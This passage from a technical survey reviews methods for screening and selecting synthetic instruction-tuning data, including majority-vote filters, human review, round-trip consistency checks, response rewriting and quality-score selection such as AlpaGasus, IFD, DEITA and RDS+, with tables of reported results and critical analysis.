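This matters for DS2-Instruct because four of its seven benchmarks are multiple-choice and a fifth uses yes, no or maybe. One question in the paper is about how "basic set operations" and "verified observation" interact when someone evaluates an argument. The question makes little sense, but a model could still choose the same letter in three of five replies. Requiring all five to agree would cut the chance of random guesses passing to 0.4% when there are four options, but it would also drop more hard problems.

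One of the researchers checked 500 pairs that had passed the filter. The instruction was valid in 96.8% of the mathematics pairs and 92.4% of the medical pairs. Xu and colleagues don't report a rejection rate or an audit of unfiltered questions, so it isn't clear how much the filter contributed to these rates. Student models did better with the filter than without it, but part of that gain may come from using the majority answer as the response.

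### Human review

Human review is the most expensive screen, so it usually comes last. For *QUARCH*, a test of computer design knowledge, Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first had a judge model filter generated multiple-choice questions. Three experts then independently reviewed each remaining question, removing those that had no definite answer or were too narrow. The 1,547 questions they kept required at least 4,641 reviews. That much review may be worthwhile for a benchmark, where one bad question affects every model's score, but it is impractical for a million training examples.

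Human reviewers also disagree with one another. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions for DROP, a reading test that requires reasoning about quantities in a passage, and CondaQA, a reading test about what follows from a negated statement. One of the researchers and 16 outside language-processing researchers judged whether a sample of the questions met the tests' guidelines.

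The reported percentages imply that the insider and the outsiders agreed on 17 of 31 CondaQA questions and 23 of 32 DROP questions. This is about the agreement expected by chance if each side had approved as many questions as it did but chosen them at random. The samples are small, and the guidelines require more than clarity. Even so, a single person's audit, like those of Self-Instruct and DS2-Instruct, is less reliable than its precise figures make it seem.

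### Filtering repeatedly, and the effect on difficulty

Gill and colleagues raised the share of valid questions by revising their prompt and adding filters one at a time. In the filtered versions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote eight questions for each passage, and the pipeline kept the first that passed every filter. Each filter was a separate call to a model. One researcher checked 16 questions from each version.

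| Version of the DROP pipeline | Valid questions |
|---|---|
| Instructions written for human workers | 62.5% |
| New prompt | 25% |
| Filter for questions that are too simple | 31% |
| Filters for several questions in one and for wrong answer types | 44% |
| Nine types of reasoning described in the prompt | 75% |
| Filter for questions that need outside knowledge | 100% |

The final version scored 88.7% on a larger sample of 115 questions. This drop is unsurprising, because a sample of 16 has a 15% chance of containing no invalid questions if the true rate is 88.7%, and picking the version with the best small-sample score makes a lucky result more likely.

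The largest gain came from changing the prompt rather than from a filter. But a similar change to the CondaQA prompt lowered validity from 81% to 37.5%, so Gill and colleagues went back to the previous version, which scored 72.8% on a larger sample. A project that copies another's filters should therefore check them on its own data.

Generated questions can be valid but still easier for models than questions written by people. Gill and colleagues tested five models on both kinds, using only generated questions that had passed the validity check. All five scored higher on the generated questions, by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by 0.4 to 14 points on CondaQA.

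The DROP gap probably exaggerates the difference in difficulty. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written sample and 84.8 on the generated one, but it scored 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 human-written questions. The small sample seems to have been unusually hard. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which could remove hard questions in the same way as DS2-Instruct's filter. They suspect their detailed prompts and filters may have made the questions more valid but easier, but they did not test this separately.

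### What a screen's mistakes cost

Suppose a pipeline generates 10,000 instructions and 15% are bad. A judge catches 80% of the bad ones but also rejects 10% of the good ones. It removes 1,200 of the 1,500 bad instructions and 850 of the 8,500 good ones. This leaves 7,950 instructions, of which 300 are bad.

The share of bad instructions falls from 15% to 3.8%, but 41% of the rejected instructions were good. A second judge with the same error rates can make the screen stricter or more lenient. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, the results are:

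| Rule | Good instructions kept | Bad instructions kept | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 8,500 | 1,500 | 15% |
| One judge | 7,650 | 300 | 3.8% |
| Drop if either judge rejects | 6,885 | 60 | 0.9% |
| Drop only if both judges reject | 8,415 | 540 | 6.0% |

Compared with one judge, the strict rule removes 240 more bad instructions and 765 more good ones. That makes sense if new instructions are easy to produce and bad ones do serious harm. But two judges often make the same mistakes, especially if they are copies of one model, so adding a second judge will usually change the results less than in the table.

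A screen discards more good instructions for each bad one it removes when the data is cleaner. In Self-Instruct's audit, only 8% of the instructions did not describe a valid task. At that rate, the single judge would remove 640 bad instructions and 920 good ones.

The good instructions that a judge rejects are also probably the longer, stranger or more difficult ones, so screening can remove some of the variety that the pipeline added. Comparing rejection rates by topic and task type, as in the table of German law questions, can show where this is happening.

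A team can estimate its screening error rates by hand-checking a random sample of accepted instructions and another of rejected ones. In this example, 200 accepted instructions would include about eight bad ones, and 200 rejected ones would include about 83 good ones. Scaled up, that is roughly 320 bad instructions kept and 850 good ones lost. Checking only the accepted instructions, as Xu and colleagues did, doesn't show how many good ones were lost.

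### When to keep a request that has no answer

Real users forget attachments, misremember facts and leave out details. If screening removes every such request, the student model has no training examples where the right response is to point out the problem, and it may learn to answer these requests anyway. CondaQA partly allows for this, since "don't know" is a valid answer to its questions.

A flawed request is worth keeping if a user might plausibly send it and the response identifies what is wrong:

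| Request | Response to train on |
|---|---|
| How many days are in the month? | Which month do you mean? Most have 30 or 31 days, and February has 28 or 29. |
| Translate the paragraph below into French. | There is no paragraph in your message. Please paste it and I'll translate it. |
| Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize? | She didn't. She accepted the chemistry prize in 1911. |
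| Phone my dentist and move my appointment to Friday. | I can't make calls, but I can draft a message for you to send. |

These requests need new responses because the teacher's existing ones may be guesses. If three of its five responses to the first request happened to be 30, DS2-Instruct's filter would keep the request, and the student would be trained to answer 30.

The dataset should also include similar requests that can be answered, such as the question about March. Otherwise the student may learn to respond with a clarifying question whenever it gets a question about days or a request to translate. Developers can remove gibberish that no user would write. Requests beyond the student's abilities need the most care, because the right response depends on the tools available. For example, a student trained to respond that it can't make calls may keep giving that response after someone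 connects it to a phone.

None of these screening studies measured how many unanswerable requests a dataset should contain. A cautious approach is to start with a small share, then count how often the student invents answers to unanswerable requests and how often it declines to answer clear ones.

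## Making the response fit the instruction

A clear instruction can still be paired with the wrong response. A response fits its instruction if it answers what was asked, answers all of it, and leaves out material that the instruction gives no reason to include. For example, if the instruction is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk, and how do I stop the shell from cracking?", the response should give the boiling time and explain how to prevent cracking.

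| Response | Fit |
|---|---|
| Boil it for about six minutes. To avoid cracks, lower it gently into the water with a spoon. | Fits |
| Fresh eggs keep for several weeks in the fridge. | Answers a different question |
| About six minutes. | Leaves out the shell |
| Both answers, followed by a recipe for egg salad | Includes material nobody asked for |

All four responses are accurate and well written, so a judge that checks only quality might accept them all. A response can also fit the instruction but be false. If the first response said 20 minutes instead of six, it would be wrong but would still fit.

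*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* includes a web page that answers its generated instruction but opens with unrelated material. A backward model wrote a clear question for the page, asking when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe and whether it made any recordings there. The page begins by congratulating the conductor Bernard Haitink on an award and announcing his next visit. It then answers the whole question, explaining that Georg Solti took the orchestra to the Soviet Union and Hungary in November 1990, and that it recorded a Bruckner symphony in Leningrad and a Mahler symphony in Vienna. A student model trained on this pair would learn to start with congratulations to someone the user never mentioned.

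### The round-trip check

A round-trip check tests a generated instruction by answering it afresh. Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, used it for questions about a passage:

1. One model picks a short answer from the passage. In a passage about baseball, it picks "1903".
2. A second model reads the passage and the answer, and writes the question "when did the red sox first go to the world series".
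3. A third model reads the passage and the question, without being told the answer, and finds its own.
4. A program keeps the question if the two answers match. Here both are 1903.

Two essays never match word for word, so longer responses need a judge model. If *M*(*I*) is a new answer to instruction *I*, written without sight of the original response *R*, the pipeline keeps the pair when

$$J\big(R, M(I)\big) = 1$$

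where *J* is 1 if the judge finds that the two texts agree in content and 0 if it doesn't.

Alberti and colleagues reviewed a sample by hand. Of the 46 examples that passed the check, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that failed, so the check helped, but most of the examples it kept were still incorrect. Only 30% to 40% of the 8 million candidates passed, depending on the models that wrote them. If the rates in the sample held throughout, the check also discarded between two fifths and half of all the correct examples.

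Both kinds of mistake are easy to produce with longer texts:

| Instruction | Source text | New answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a famous tower | An article about the Eiffel Tower | A description of the Eiffel Tower | Wrongly kept |
| When did the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first tour Russia and Eastern Europe? | The tour was in 1990 | The tour was in 1971 | Wrongly dropped |

The tower instruction passes by luck, since a description of the Tower of Pisa would be just as good an answer. Repeating the check makes a lucky pass less likely. If the model describes the Eiffel Tower 70% of the time, the instruction has a 70% chance of passing once but only a 17% chance of passing five times in a row. The orchestra question is sound, but the model can't supply the correct date. Llama 2 70B actually gave the 1971 answer when answering from memory, and added recordings of Tchaikovsky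 and Shostakovich that aren't on the page.

Giving the source to the answering model would fix the second mistake but make the first worse, because the article would reveal which tower to describe. Alberti and colleagues could safely include the passage because their student also receives it. When the student will receive only the instruction, the answering model should too. A pipeline can then send the rejected pairs to a second judge that has the source and decides whether the source answers the question.

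*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) measured the check's benefits and drawbacks. The researchers trained two question-answering models, BERT-Large and a stronger BERT with 345 million parameters, on generated questions. The scores are the percentage of exactly correct answers on the SQuAD reading benchmark.

| Source of the answers | Filter | Questions | BERT-Large | Stronger BERT |
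|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | None | 42,472 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| People | Round-trip check | 24,310 | 76.5 | 84.0 |
| People | Two questions per answer, then the check | 47,772 | 81.7 | 85.6 |
| A model | None | 229,297 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| A model | Round-trip check | 93,866 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| A model | Two questions per answer, then the check | 184,992 | 85.2 | 87.1 |

The check helped a great deal when a model had picked the answers, many of which were poor. But when people had picked them, the check discarded more than 40% of the questions and made the weaker model worse. Writing a second question for each answer made up for the loss, since each answer then had two chances to pass.

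The discarded examples may also be the most useful ones. *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* (2020) points out that a good question can fail the check because it is too hard for the model doing the checking. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) therefore replaces the answer instead of dropping the question, and keeps the new answer if the model is confident enough in it. That combination gave the best results of the filters tested. Stronger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 answers its own questions a second time as a check, which misses any error it makes twice.

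The check can also run from the response back to the instruction. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) had a model infer the question from a solution and then judge whether the inferred question matched the real one. The model doesn't need to know the answer, and the method is well suited to finding responses that drift off the subject. From the orchestra page, a model would probably infer a question about Haitink. But many instructions can fit one text, so a mismatch only suggests that the response is a poor fit.

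Lee and Liang combined this step with checks of facts and correctness, and accepted a solution only if it passed all three checks five times. Training Qwen3-4B on the accepted solutions raised its average on two mathematics competitions by 8.4 points, compared with 4.9 points when they filtered with a single correctness prompt. They didn't test the inferred question alone. The full procedure used four times as many calls to the model per solution, and when they sampled few solutions per question, strict filtering could leave too little data to train on.

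### HSS-Synth

*HSS-Synth* (2026) combines a round-trip check with a rewritten response. It produces data for 14 fields in the humanities and social sciences, where there is rarely one right answer to compare with. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, does the work at every stage:

1. **Choosing documents.** The model sorts web texts, books and articles by field and rates them on 12 criteria, such as coherence and depth. It then removes menus, advertisements and other leftovers, with orders to preserve the content and the author's tone.
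2. **Writing the instruction.** The prompt asks for concrete requirements that would lead a writer to the same document: its field, genre, main argument, essential points, structure, narrative voice and length. It also asks for a persona with the author's likely attitude and tone. The instruction must not mention a source.
3. **Checking.** The model answers the instruction without the document. A judge call then compares the instruction, the document and the new answer, and accepts or rejects the instruction.
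4. **Answering.** The model answers again, this time with the document in view. It may borrow facts, examples and phrasing, but if the two conflict, the instruction takes priority.

The requirements make a match by chance less likely because they leave less to guess. They also make the instructions long, at 253 tokens on average, and few users write requests like that. The judge mainly checks whether the instruction contains the document's core content. It uses agreement between the two texts only as supporting evidence, so a sound instruction is more likely to be kept even if the answer is poor.

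One printed example shows how lenient this can be. The document promotes a self-help model called Heart IQ and compares its four skills to the legs of a stool. Without the document, Qwen listed the four legs as opening the heart, tracking, inspired action and communication. With the document, it listed them as emotional connection, embodiment, love and authenticity, which the researchers treat as correct. The pair reached the last step even though the first answer had the central list wrong. The final answer also exceeds the requested length of about 413 tokens. The researchers count 644 but describe it as meeting the limit.

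They tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on about 230,000 pairs from each version of the pipeline and averaged its scores over eight abilities, measured by 16 benchmarks.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.73 |
| Raw documents as answers, simple instructions | 37.57 |
| Instructions with requirements and a persona | 51.26 |
| The same, with the check | 55.22 |
| The same, with the check and source-based answers | 57.84 |
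| Qwen's own tuned version | 60.70 |

Tuning on raw documents made the model much worse than not tuning it, although their simpler instructions may be part of the reason. The gain from the check is harder to interpret because about 60% of it came from long-context tasks, where tuning without the check lowered the score from 46.2 to 28.4 and tuning with it gave 47.2. The average gain on the other seven abilities was 1.8 points.

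The check may not have caused all of the four-point gain. The 55.22 version used answers that Qwen wrote without the document, but the researchers don't specify which answers the 51.26 version used. If it used the documents themselves, the gain also includes the effect of replacing every response. This is a serious possibility because, in a separate test of instructions written for the cleaned documents, GPT-4.1 judged 95.9% of 1,000 pairs to be aligned. Removing about one pair in 25 would be unlikely to raise the average by four points, though Qwen may have been a much stricter judge than GPT-4.1.

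The 2.6-point gain from the last step is easier to attribute to that step, because it changed only the answers. Four fifths of the gain came from instruction following and reading comprehension.

### Back-and-forth translation

Back-and-forth translation, a 2024 method, is an earlier version of the same repair. It generates and rates pairs much as Humpback does, but adds a rewriting step. Llama 2 70B Chat receives the instruction, with the web text as a draft answer, and is prompted to answer directly, copy from the draft where possible, leave out irrelevant material and try not to add facts.

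The researchers tuned Llama 2 base models on the results, using 12,800 pairs for the smaller models and 51,200 for the larger ones. They then measured the models' AlpacaEval win rates against text-davinci-003.

| Data | 7B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering only | 71.70% | 87.42% |
| Rewriting only | 73.44% | 90.52% |
| Filtering and rewriting | 74.38% | 91.74% |

Rewriting every pair worked better than keeping only the best ones unchanged. Rewriting and filtering together scored about a point higher than rewriting alone, which is within the margin of error for 805 prompts.

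Rewriting could have helped simply because a capable chat model wrote the responses. To test this, the researchers had the same chat model answer 25,600 of the instructions from scratch. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on those answers had a win rate of 87.58%, compared with 90.22% for one trained on rewritten texts.

They also compared the three kinds of response as collections, using a measure called MAUVE. It turns each text into an embedding, groups similar embeddings into clusters, and compares how two collections are spread over the clusters. A score of 1 means the collections are indistinguishable, and a score near 0 means they barely overlap.

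| Collections compared | MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Two separate samples of answers from scratch | 0.960 |
| Answers from scratch and rewritten texts | 0.340 |
| Answers from scratch and original web texts | 0.034 |

Rewritten texts are much closer to the model's own writing than web texts are, but still clearly different from it. The researchers describe them as lying between the two, which is plausible, but they don't report a score for rewritten texts against the original web texts, so we don't know how far apart those are. MAUVE also doesn't test whether rewriting preserved the facts in each text.

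Individual examples are more informative about that. One instruction asks why nobody rides the train in San Jose. The rewritten answer keeps the source's figures, such as the 85% of operating costs that taxpayers cover, while the answer written from scratch lists eight generic reasons, including a possible lack of Wi-Fi. But the rewriting prompt doesn't reliably prevent additions. When the source was a one-sentence announcement that Apple had acquired the music app Shazam, the chat model added quotations from executives of both companies that weren't in it. In another rewrite, the model kept the congratulations to Haitink and only moved them to the end.

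The advantage of rewriting over answering from scratch is less certain than the main result suggests. In a newer version of AlpacaEval, which compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's and adjusts for length, rewriting scored 17.90% and answering from scratch scored 17.80%.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, also found a small effect. In part of their pipeline, a model answers a backtranslated instruction without seeing the web text, then uses the text to revise its answer. Skipping the revision lowered the average on three instruction-following benchmarks from 28.4 to 27.9. Only a third of their data came from this part, which probably made the effect look smaller. The rest paired web text, as the input, with a request to rewrite it.

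Using unedited web text as the response lowered scores far more. A model trained on such data, built from the same web sources and with instructions written by the same Llama 3 70B model, averaged 13.65 on four benchmarks, compared with 28.17 for the full method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a model write the response. Showing that model the source text adds less on these tests, but their scores depend mostly on how helpful an answer sounds, so a factual error such as a wrong tour date would rarely lower them.

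### Discarding, changing or rewriting

A pipeline can do three things with a pair that doesn't fit:

| Repair | Effect on the human text | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | Lost | Losing rare facts and hard questions |
| Change the instruction | Kept word for word | A request that nobody would make |
| Rewrite the response | Many facts stay, most of the wording goes | New errors and a uniform style |

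Discarding poor pairs is the safest option for the pairs that remain, but it uses up documents quickly because few web texts are good answers. It also depends on the judge. Humpback's self-rating, for instance, accepted about as many poor pairs as good ones.

Changing the instruction is the only repair that keeps the whole human-written text. For the orchestra page, the new instruction could ask for a blog post that congratulates Haitink, announces his visit and recalls the 1990 tour. The page would fit this request, but the request is contrived, and it would have to supply the names and dates or the student might learn to invent them. An instruction detailed enough to justify every paragraph becomes an outline of the response. Changing an instruction for other reasons can also create a mismatch. *RECAST* (2025) adds constraints to existing instructions, and the old responses may not satisfy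 them. Several models therefore write new responses, and a vote picks the best.

Rewriting loses more of the human wording than the other methods do. In *HSS-Synth*, when an answer was based on a source document, the longest passage it shared with that document was about twice as long as when Qwen answered without the document, but still short for answers averaging 1,660 tokens. Rewriting also removes some of the variety that made web text attractive. In back-and-forth translation, rewritten responses had slightly fewer distinct three-word sequences than the web texts, though far more than answers written from scratch. A better rewriter also helps, as a 7-billion-parameter chat model produced worse training data than the 70-billion-parameter one.

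Some current pipelines replace both the instruction and the response. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using gpt-oss-120b to rewrite existing questions in Japanese and English so that they make sense on their own, then to write a new, complete answer to each without having to keep any of the old one. The prompt for English coding questions requires the model to copy any background passage in the question word for word, which preserves information that the answer depends on.

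When a response's only fault is extra material, deleting that material is better than a full rewrite. A model can list the numbers of the sentences that answer the instruction, and a program can copy those sentences unchanged. For the orchestra page, this would keep only the passage about Solti and the recordings. The model can't add a fact or a quotation this way, although it may delete a sentence that a remaining one depends on. If part of the answer is missing, the pipeline has to narrow the instruction or write a new response from a source that contains the missing part.

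## Whether choosing examples by quality score beats choosing at random

After screening, a project may still have far more examples than it wants to train on. It can draw a random sample, or it can score every example and keep the highest. The case for scoring has four premises:

1. Examples differ in how much a student model learns from them.
2. A score can detect the difference.
3. The highest-scoring examples together make the best training set.
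4. The gain is worth more than the scoring costs.

A score might pick out the best individual examples, but if they are all travel guides, the student model will learn little else. A random sample takes almost no work to draw and keeps the pool's mix of tasks, so a score is worth using only if the examples it selects train a better student than a random sample of the same size.

### Early successes with small datasets

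Interest in small, high-quality sets grew after *LIMA* (2023) reported competitive answers from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 1,000 curated examples. The researchers warned that such examples take a lot of mental effort to write, and that adversarial prompts could often get weak responses. *LIMA* showed that a small set can be enough for a strong base model, but people had chosen the examples, so it didn't test selection by quality score.

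Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, replaced the people with a judge model. ChatGPT rated the accuracy of each response in Alpaca's dataset from 0 to 5. If *G*(*x*) is the rating of example *x* in the full dataset *V*, the selected set is

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge \tau\}$$

A quality-score threshold of 4.5 kept 9,229 of 52,002 examples and cut the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model from 80 minutes to 14. GPT-4 rated the answers of the resulting model, AlpaGasus, above Alpaca's on all four test sets. Three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, and by majority vote AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64.

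Benchmarks with fixed answers showed much less. These are averages over the four that Chen and colleagues report, which cover reasoning, reading, code and knowledge:

| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| 9,229 random examples | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| 9,229 top-rated examples | 27.7 | 33.8 |
| All 52,002 examples | 27.9 | 34.0 |

The top-rated examples beat the random ones on every benchmark, but always by less than two points. The full dataset was slightly ahead on average because it did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

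Instruction-following difficulty, or IFD, uses the model's own loss instead of a judge. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, define it as the average loss per token of the response *R* given the instruction and input, divided by its loss without them:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{L(R \mid I, X)}{L(R)}$$

An IFD of 0.5 means the prompt halves the loss, and an IFD of 1 means it doesn't help. Li and colleagues first tuned a model briefly on 1,000 varied examples, then used it to score the rest. They discarded examples that scored above 1, because the response probably didn't match the instruction, and kept the highest-scoring remaining examples as the most useful.

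This selects the examples closest to the cut-off for a mismatch. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (2025) interprets a high IFD as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or unhelpful. The ratio alone doesn't show which interpretation is right. "Write a poem about the sea" is clear, but it does little to help a model predict the words of any one poem.

A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on the top 5% of Alpaca's data, ranked by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), had an AlpacaEval win rate of 34.7%, compared with 26.5% for the official Alpaca model. But its MMLU score was lower, at 36.5 compared with 41.7. Models tuned on random subsets did worse than the model tuned on the full data, and those tuned on the subsets with the lowest IFD did worst. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) describes using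 IFD to keep the top tenth of a large pool, about 1.75 million examples.

DEITA, from *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (2023), multiplies a score for the instruction's complexity by one for the response's quality:

$$s(x) = c(x)\, q(x)$$

DEITA uses two small models, trained on ChatGPT's ratings, to score each example's complexity and quality. It ranks the examples by these scores, then goes down the list and adds an example only if its embedding is far enough from those already chosen. Models trained on the selected examples matched or beat open models trained on ten times as much data.

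### Chasing Random

These methods had succeeded on different datasets, set sizes and tests. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used the same conditions to compare AlpaGasus, IFD, DEITA and a rule that picks the longest responses. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from each of four datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, FLAN and Evol-Instruct), tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them, and compared the results with those from random samples across more than 60 configurations.

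| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Only DEITA beat random selection throughout |
| MMLU alone | Random selection did worst |
| MMLU and other multiple-choice tests | Random selection was competitive, especially with larger sets |
| IFEval, with checkable requirements | Random selection was competitive |
| LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize the better response | The full dataset beat every subset, selected or random |

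The rankings also changed with the size of the set. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. DEITA still beat random selection at 10,000, but its lead shrank by nearly 15%. AlpacaEval and IFEval scores were only weakly correlated for the smallest sets, and the correlation was close to negative for the largest.

Some of these reversals are probably noise. Diddee and Ippolito used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts, which can give a standard error of nearly three percentage points. In a check with 1,000 selected examples, every MMLU score fell between 34.3% and 35.4%, so a change in rank could reflect a tiny difference. But this noise also makes the early successes less convincing, since most of them came from one or two datasets.

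### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested nine selection methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, an open instruction-tuned model. This pool was closer in size to those used for current models. They tuned Llama 2 7B and measured knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, code, chat and two kinds of reading comprehension.

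Their own method, RDS+, scores an example by its similarity to the target tasks. It needs tens to hundreds of query examples from those tasks. The model turns each token of a text into a vector *h*ⱼ, and RDS+ averages the vectors from the final layer with weights *w*ⱼ that depend on position:

$$h(x) = \sum_j w_j h_j(x), \qquad S(v, d) = \cos\big(h(v), h(d)\big)$$

where *v* is a query example and *d* is a candidate from the pool. The query examples take turns, each adding its most similar remaining candidate, until the set is full. This measures relevance rather than quality. If the target is arithmetic, a wrongly solved arithmetic problem can score well.

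In the first two columns below, each target task has its own dataset and model. In the third, one model trains on a single dataset for all seven tasks. The scores are averages over the seven tests.

| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
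| Medium loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed model | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Similarity, GTR model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| LESS | 44.2 | Not run | Not run |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Tülu 2's own mixture, chosen by people | | | 49.5 |

LESS compares the gradients of candidates and query examples, which took too much compute to do for the full pool. The methods that use only the loss, including IFD, did worse than random selection in every column of the results. When selecting 10,000 examples, they did even worse with a larger pool, presumably because it contained more odd examples.

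IFD's average combines very uneven results. With 326,000 examples, it reached 57.4% on AlpacaEval, well above the 43.2% for balanced random selection. On SQuAD, where the answer is usually a few words from a passage, it scored 17.0, compared with 87.9 for balanced random selection. The 2023 tests of IFD relied heavily on judges that compare chat answers, and IFD still does well on that kind of evaluation.

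Training on the 6% of the pool that RDS+ selected worked as well as training on all of it (50.9 against 50.8), and selecting over a million examples with RDS+ worked better than using the full pool. Part of RDS+'s advantage comes from using query examples that resembled the test questions, so Ivison and colleagues also tried other sources of queries. Prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, gave 50.4, but real conversations from WildChat gave 47.8, barely above balanced random selection.

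A second pool, from Tülu 3, gave smaller gains. With 939,000 examples and Llama 3.1 8B, RDS+ scored 76.1, random selection 74.6 and the official mixture 73.3. When RDS+ used Arena Hard queries to select examples, it scored only 67.3 on this pool. RDS+ is useful when the queries represent the tasks the student model will have to do, but with badly chosen queries it can score well below random selection.

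### Why scores favor long, conventional responses

The way IFD is calculated favors long responses. Suppose the instruction lowers the loss on the first 20 tokens of a response from 4 to 2 per token. After that, the earlier tokens make the subject clear, and the loss is 2 per token with or without the instruction.

| Length of response | Loss with instruction | Loss without it | IFD |
|---|---|---|---|
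| 20 tokens | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 200 tokens | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.91 |

The longer response gets a much higher IFD score, even though the instruction helps just as much in predicting its opening. A set chosen for high IFD therefore contains few short answers, which may be why this method did so badly on SQuAD.

The choice of sources also matters. Ivison and colleagues attribute IFD's AlpacaEval score to a preference for text from GPT models. But their paper links IFD with FLAN, a collection of traditional language tasks, and high loss with ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Their explanation makes sense only if IFD is linked with ShareGPT and high loss with FLAN.

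*Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) reports that DEITA's complexity score strongly favors long sequences. *FiNE* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that judges give low scores to complex instructions, often because the answers to them are inaccurate or unhelpful. A judge can also misrate a response if it doesn't first produce its own answer. Judges recognize familiar answers to familiar questions more easily, so conventional examples are likely to survive screening. If another judge with similar preferences then evaluates the model trained on the selected examples, the selection can look better than it is.

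Some scores favor long examples, but one method described below uses a score that favors short ones, because an average over fewer tokens varies more and so is more likely to be extreme. The method therefore divides the pool into ten groups by length and takes the same number of examples from each.

### Keeping the selected set varied

He and colleagues saw what a judge's preferences do to a dataset. After they filtered a Chinese version of Alpaca with GPT-4's answers, fewer than 1,000 examples of mathematics, reasoning and code remained, compared with about 5,000 in other categories. They responded in three steps:

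1. Their filter rates the instruction's reasonableness, its difficulty and the answer's accuracy separately. It keeps a reasonable, difficult instruction even if the answer is wrong.
2. A stronger model writes a new answer, compares it with the old one and keeps the better.
3. The model writes harder versions of the mathematics examples and new examples for the other categories. A distance rule removes most of the new examples outside mathematics that resemble existing ones.

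Yi-1.5-9B scored 4.12 out of 10 on AlignBench, a Chinese chat test, after tuning on the original 49,000 examples. The three steps raised the score to 4.40, then 4.51, then 4.85, so refilling the thinned topics in the last step added slightly more than the filter had in the first. The final set had only about 15,000 examples.

The filter by itself also did better than AlpaGasus (4.29) and random selection (4.19) with equally large sets. On a test of truthfulness, however, the student scored 47.3 when trained on randomly selected examples, 47.1 with the new filter and 42.9 with AlpaGasus, which selects for accurate answers.

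Combination++, a method from Mirza and colleagues, uses quotas to prevent thinning. It sorts instructions into seven task types and uses a different quality score for several of them. A mathematics solution, for example, gets the score of its weakest step. Combination++ multiplies quality by difficulty, which a model predicts from how often 18 other models failed on similar items. Within each task type, it groups the examples by meaning and takes the best one from each group. It skips groups with no good example and fills the remaining places with the next-best examples overall.

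Researchers selected 100,000 of 707,000 examples and used them to tune five base models with 1.7 to 10 billion parameters. Averaged over the models and 13 benchmarks, the selection method Combination++ beat random selection, DEITA, choosing the longest responses, and training on the full pool. With Mistral 7B, even 50,000 examples chosen by Combination++ were enough to beat the full pool. But Combination++ only tied with random selection on MT-Bench, and it had no advantage on a pool in which two task types made up nearly all the data. Combination++ restored the balance between task types in that pool and DEITA made the imbalance worse, but random selection scored higher than both, though not significantly.

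Another option is to fill half the set with top-scoring examples and half at random. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, give a reason for this that goes beyond variety. Their score estimates how much a training example *x* would lower the loss on a target example *z*. For one small training step of size *η*, the reduction is approximately

$$\ell(\theta, z) - \ell(\theta_x, z) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta, z), \nabla \ell(\theta, x) \big\rangle$$

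where *θ* are the model's parameters before the step and *θ*ₓ those after it. Swapping *x* and *z* leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Instead of training on every candidate separately, the method can therefore train once on the target examples and see which candidates' losses change most.

The model in this calculation has already trained on a random sample, so the score estimates how much an example adds to such a sample. If the final set contains only top-scoring examples, that estimate may not apply. Two examples that teach the same thing can both score high, although the second adds little once the first is in the set.

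Jain and colleagues compared using only top-scoring examples with mixing in random ones, training Llama 3 8B on up to 8,192 selected examples. Mixing worked better in three of five setups, and using only top-scoring examples worked better in the other two. Mixed selection gave a lower loss on the target data than purely random selection, but like RDS+, it requires examples of the target task.

### Repairing low-rated examples

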